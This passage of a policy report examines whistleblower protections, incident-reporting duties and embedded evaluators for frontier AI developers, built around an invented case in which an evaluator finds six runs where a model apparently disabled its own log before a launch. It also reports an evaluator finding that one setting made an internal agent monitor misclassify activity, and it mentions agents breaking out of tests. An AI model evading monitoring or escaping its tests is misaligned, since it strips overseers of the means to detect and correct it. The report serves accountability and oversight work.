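If she writes to the Attorney General on the 13th instead, the state would know a week before the release, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a release. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, while a delay would cost the company $20 million, so it could launch on schedule and pay the penalty. The public might never learn the details, because California's public records law does not apply to such reports. The Attorney General may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

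The evaluator takes most of the risk. If the company dismisses her, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule gives employees strong protection. She can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the court must consider how her treatment would affect colleagues who might want to speak. But she would still have to sue a much richer opponent, in an industry where few other companies could employ her.

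### The European rules

Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) has applied the EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019) to breaches of the Act since August 2026. The Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including former staff, the self-employed, trainees and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It would therefore protect the contractor whom SB 53 leaves out.

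The Directive also covers some conduct that is dangerous but lawful, because its definition of a breach includes acts that defeat the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that arise from those models' capabilities. An evaluator could argue that her company defeats the purpose of this requirement when it shelves an unexplained result to protect a launch date.

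She may report to the company or go straight to a public authority, which normally has to acknowledge her report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in complicated cases. If nobody takes appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger, she may go to the press and keep her protection. The European Commission also has more power than California's Attorney General. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for refusing. The maximum fine for a company with revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million.

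The Commission would still be very unlikely to gather enough evidence to act within eight days. Most leading developers employ their evaluators in the United States. The Directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so an evaluator in Dublin could use it to defend her job, but a colleague in San Francisco probably could not.

### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the health committee's chairman in support.

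In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described the bill as pending on 5 November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), published on 17 November, reported that the defence act was also unfinished. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal in the next one.

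The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a supervisor, a regulator, the US Attorney General or any member of Congress. They would not have to show that anyone had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of an OpenAI employee who foresees, before July 2026, that agents might break out of their tests and reach another company's systems. Under current law, it is unclear whether that employee could safely warn the government.

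Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps. The most serious for a finding under deadline is that the bill protects a report of danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond", which it does not define. Suppose the head of safety uses what Rayner calls diversion and invites the evaluator to join his working group on logging standards, which will report in January. A company lawyer could call this an appropriate response and argue that she had no protection when she went to Congress on the 13th.

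Gitau and colleagues want to delete the phrase. A company should arguably have the chance to correct a problem before its staff go to the government, but a fixed period would provide this more clearly. The law could, for example, protect any employee who has waited three working days for a written answer, or who cannot wait because the danger is imminent.

The bill also leaves out employees of outside evaluation organisations, because their contract is with their own employer rather than the developer. Such an evaluator might notice that a developer has reported only its favourable results. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The bill's protection for reporting violations is also limited to federal law, so it would not protect an employee who reports only that her company has broken SB 53. Gitau and colleagues would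 extend this protection to reports of violations of state AI laws.

Retaliation remains difficult to prove under either law. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company says her objections played no part in the dismissal, and she disputes the reason it gave. Gitau and colleagues suggest that courts should presume retaliation if an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer proves otherwise. They also want the law to mention shares explicitly. The bill promises double back pay, but senior staff at an AI developer may lose shares worth far more than their salary.

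If the bill were law, the evaluator could call a senator on the 13th. The senator could not stop the release, but could ask the chief executive about the six runs before the release, in public if necessary. That would probably reveal the finding faster than a letter to California's Attorney General. The evaluator's remedy would come much later, after a complaint or a lawsuit.

### What confidentiality agreements can still do

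SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to prevent disclosures that the law protects. A confidentiality agreement can still bind an employee who wants to speak to a journalist or an outside researcher. In a June 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that such agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

The federal bill would stop employers from enforcing an agreement against someone who has made a protected disclosure, and employees could not waive this protection. But it would not stop a company from putting a frightening clause in the contract. An employee who reads that she may never discuss confidential information with anyone is likely to obey, even if no court would enforce the clause, because she would have to hire a lawyer to find that out. Gitau and colleagues recommend copying an SEC rule that forbids companies from doing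 anything to impede reporting. A developer could do much of this voluntarily by listing at the top of every agreement the officials staff may always speak to.

### Duties to report and to submit to audit

A duty to report moves the risk from the employee to the company, which must inform the authorities even if no employee is willing to come forward. The following table applies the main duties to the six runs. The EU row gives the deadlines from the AI Act's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act.

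| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Applied to the six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Arguable; due on the 25th |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | No |
| California's SB 53 | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Summary every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets | Perhaps, in a summary |
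| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | Due by the 13th, if the developer decides on the 10th that it is one |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No, because nobody has come to harm |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Passage of time | Independent audit once a year | Probably after release |
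| White House accord | None in law | None in law | Only if the company chooses |

Most of the critical safety incidents defined in SB 53 involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, but this does not count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The evaluator could argue that this exclusion does not apply, because her test was designed to measure unattended work, not to make the model interfere with its log. A company lawyer would reply that switching off a program is not deception. Even if she won the argument, the company could lawfully wait until five days after the release to report the incident.

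New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours would fall before the launch. But according to a December 2025 description of the RAISE Act by Governor Kathy Hochul's office, that period begins when the developer *determines* that an incident has occurred. General Motors used the same kind of starting point to postpone its five-day deadline for years.

In the EU, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines are useful after an accident, but the six runs are a warning that one could happen. The authorities are more likely to learn of a warning from the report on a model's risks that signatories give the Commission, normally by the day of release, though what they learn would depend on how the company described the result.

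*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Illinois's law, which requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with its requirements. A yearly audit has about a 2 per cent chance of falling in the eight days before a particular launch. More often, the auditor would discover after the launch that the company had held the finding back. The developer also selects and pays the auditor. In the fraud study, auditors revealed fewer cases than journalists did, even though auditors had a professional duty to examine the accounts.

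On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the signatories agreed to "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor with full access might well find the six runs. But if the board committee has already decided to wait, the accord gives nobody the power or duty to tell anyone else.

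Congress may replace some of the duties set by state law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require developers to report safety incidents and accept review by independent verification organisations. According to the office of one of its backers, the bill would bring the California, New York and Illinois frontier safety rules under federal law.

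Senators have discussed going further. In Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Senate aide and a lobbyist describe a proposal to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also considering letting the government block an unsafe release, a decision the developer could challenge in federal court. This power would be the only one of these measures aimed directly at the eight days before the launch. But Trump has suggested he would not sign new AI rules, and a Republican objection blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 1 October 2026).

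### Too many reports, and too few written findings

Requiring companies to report every worrying test result can lead officials to investigate fewer serious cases than a narrower rule would, because officials have limited time. Suppose developers send 1,000 reports a year, of which 20 need action, and officials have time to investigate 200. If they cannot tell from the first page which reports matter, they will investigate about four of the 20. If a narrower rule produces only 250 reports and misses five of the serious cases, officials will investigate about 12 of the remaining 15.

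Penalties can make the problem worse. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows that if the fine for failing to report suspected money laundering is too high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that are barely suspicious, and the reports become less informative. SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to report an incident but not for reporting too many. Its narrow definitions keep the number of reports down for now, but legislators who lower the threshold should expect more defensive reports. They could ask for a few lines on a short list of named events, as the intelligence agencies did with CRITIC, and request the full record only when those lines justify it.

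Legal risk can also discourage companies from writing findings down. Charnock and colleagues cite the American bank Capital One, which hired a security consultant to investigate a breach of its systems. A federal court later ordered the bank to hand over the consultant's report. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the next consultant should brief executives by phone, much as some GM staff stopped taking notes. The executive might still hear about the six runs, but no dated record would show what she heard before approving the release.

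SB 53 only partly addresses this. A developer that removes information from a document it must publish has to keep the full version for five years, but this rule does not cover findings that were never written down. A law could require developers to make a dated record of any result that meets a listed description, and provide that promptly sending the record to a regulator is not an admission of fault. Keeping the record would then be less risky for the company than not having one.

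### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models, staff and records. The evaluator can discover a finding that neither the company nor a whistleblower has reported.

METR carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, which made Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know the company's infrastructure. An evaluator testing a model over the internet would have had little chance of finding it.

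The second assessment was the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. It was harder to do well because the investigators could not question the model involved or examine data from the infrastructure directly. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Both assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe took place before these promises, so they are not evidence that either company has kept its promise. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers a few weeks after the promises, which may make its staff wary of talking to embedded evaluators.

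Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators escalate their concerns in steps. The developer would first name a senior employee responsible for safety, who must review the findings and oversee the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As such assessments mature, particularly serious concerns should go to a government body if the other routes have failed. The evaluators would also publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

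In the invented case, an embedded evaluator might see the six runs on the 11th, raise them with the senior employee that afternoon, and take them to the board committee on the 12th. The committee then decides to wait, and the evaluator has no one else to raise them with. The next quarterly report could be almost three months away, and would be about six weeks away on average. Escalating to government matters most in this case, but Charnock and colleagues leave that step for later, and it needs an official with the authority and knowledge to respond.

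Until there is one, a developer and its evaluators could agree in advance on a much smaller disclosure. If the company releases a model while a serious concern remains unresolved, the evaluator would be free to publish one sentence saying so. The sentence would reveal nothing useful to a competitor or a hacker, but customers and journalists would know what to ask before the launch. The committee would also know, when it made its decision, that the evaluator could publish it.

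### An inspector who needs an invitation

Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site inspection is normal in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Inspectors in those industries usually have legal authority, so a nuclear plant cannot refuse an inspector because his last report was embarrassing. An AI developer can decline to invite METR back for that reason. METR admitted that concern about deterring other developers affected how it drafted its report on OpenAI, though it had taken no payment.

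An evaluation organisation that did accept payment would have a further reason for caution. Suppose it earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points, publishing it costs the organisation $2 million in expected revenue. Even honest staff may then see the mock servers as a fair objection. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators to companies, so that no single developer could end an evaluator's income.

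Individual evaluators may also hope for a job at the company they are assessing. In the United States, some senior bank examiners may not accept paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it. Charnock and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods mainly to keep trade secrets from competitors, but extending them to jobs at the developer would also give evaluators less reason to please it. But this might deter qualified people, who are already scarce, from becoming evaluators.

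Developers have reasonable worries about letting outsiders in. An evaluator may overhear plans unrelated to safety, or leave knowing how to break into a system. Charnock and colleagues suggest restricting evaluators to company computers and checking what they take out of the building. They also note that a developer's own employees can often move straight to a competitor, so a well-supervised evaluator may be the smaller risk.

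They also suggest exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the evaluators publish anything, as one way to reduce the developer's legal and reputational risk. But the executive could use such a clause to end the assessment on the 13th and keep the six runs quiet until after the launch. If developers will not accept evaluators without an exit clause, the contract should at least let the evaluators announce that the developer has used it, and when.

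Whistleblower law also needs to take better account of outside evaluators. The outside evaluator embedded at the company is the person most likely to understand the six logs, and he already has permission to see confidential material. Yet SB 53 protects the company's own evaluator if she sends the logs to the Attorney General, whose staff may not understand them, but not if she shows them to the embedded evaluator. Adding embedded evaluators to the list of protected recipients would let her show him the logs on the 12th, with eight days left.
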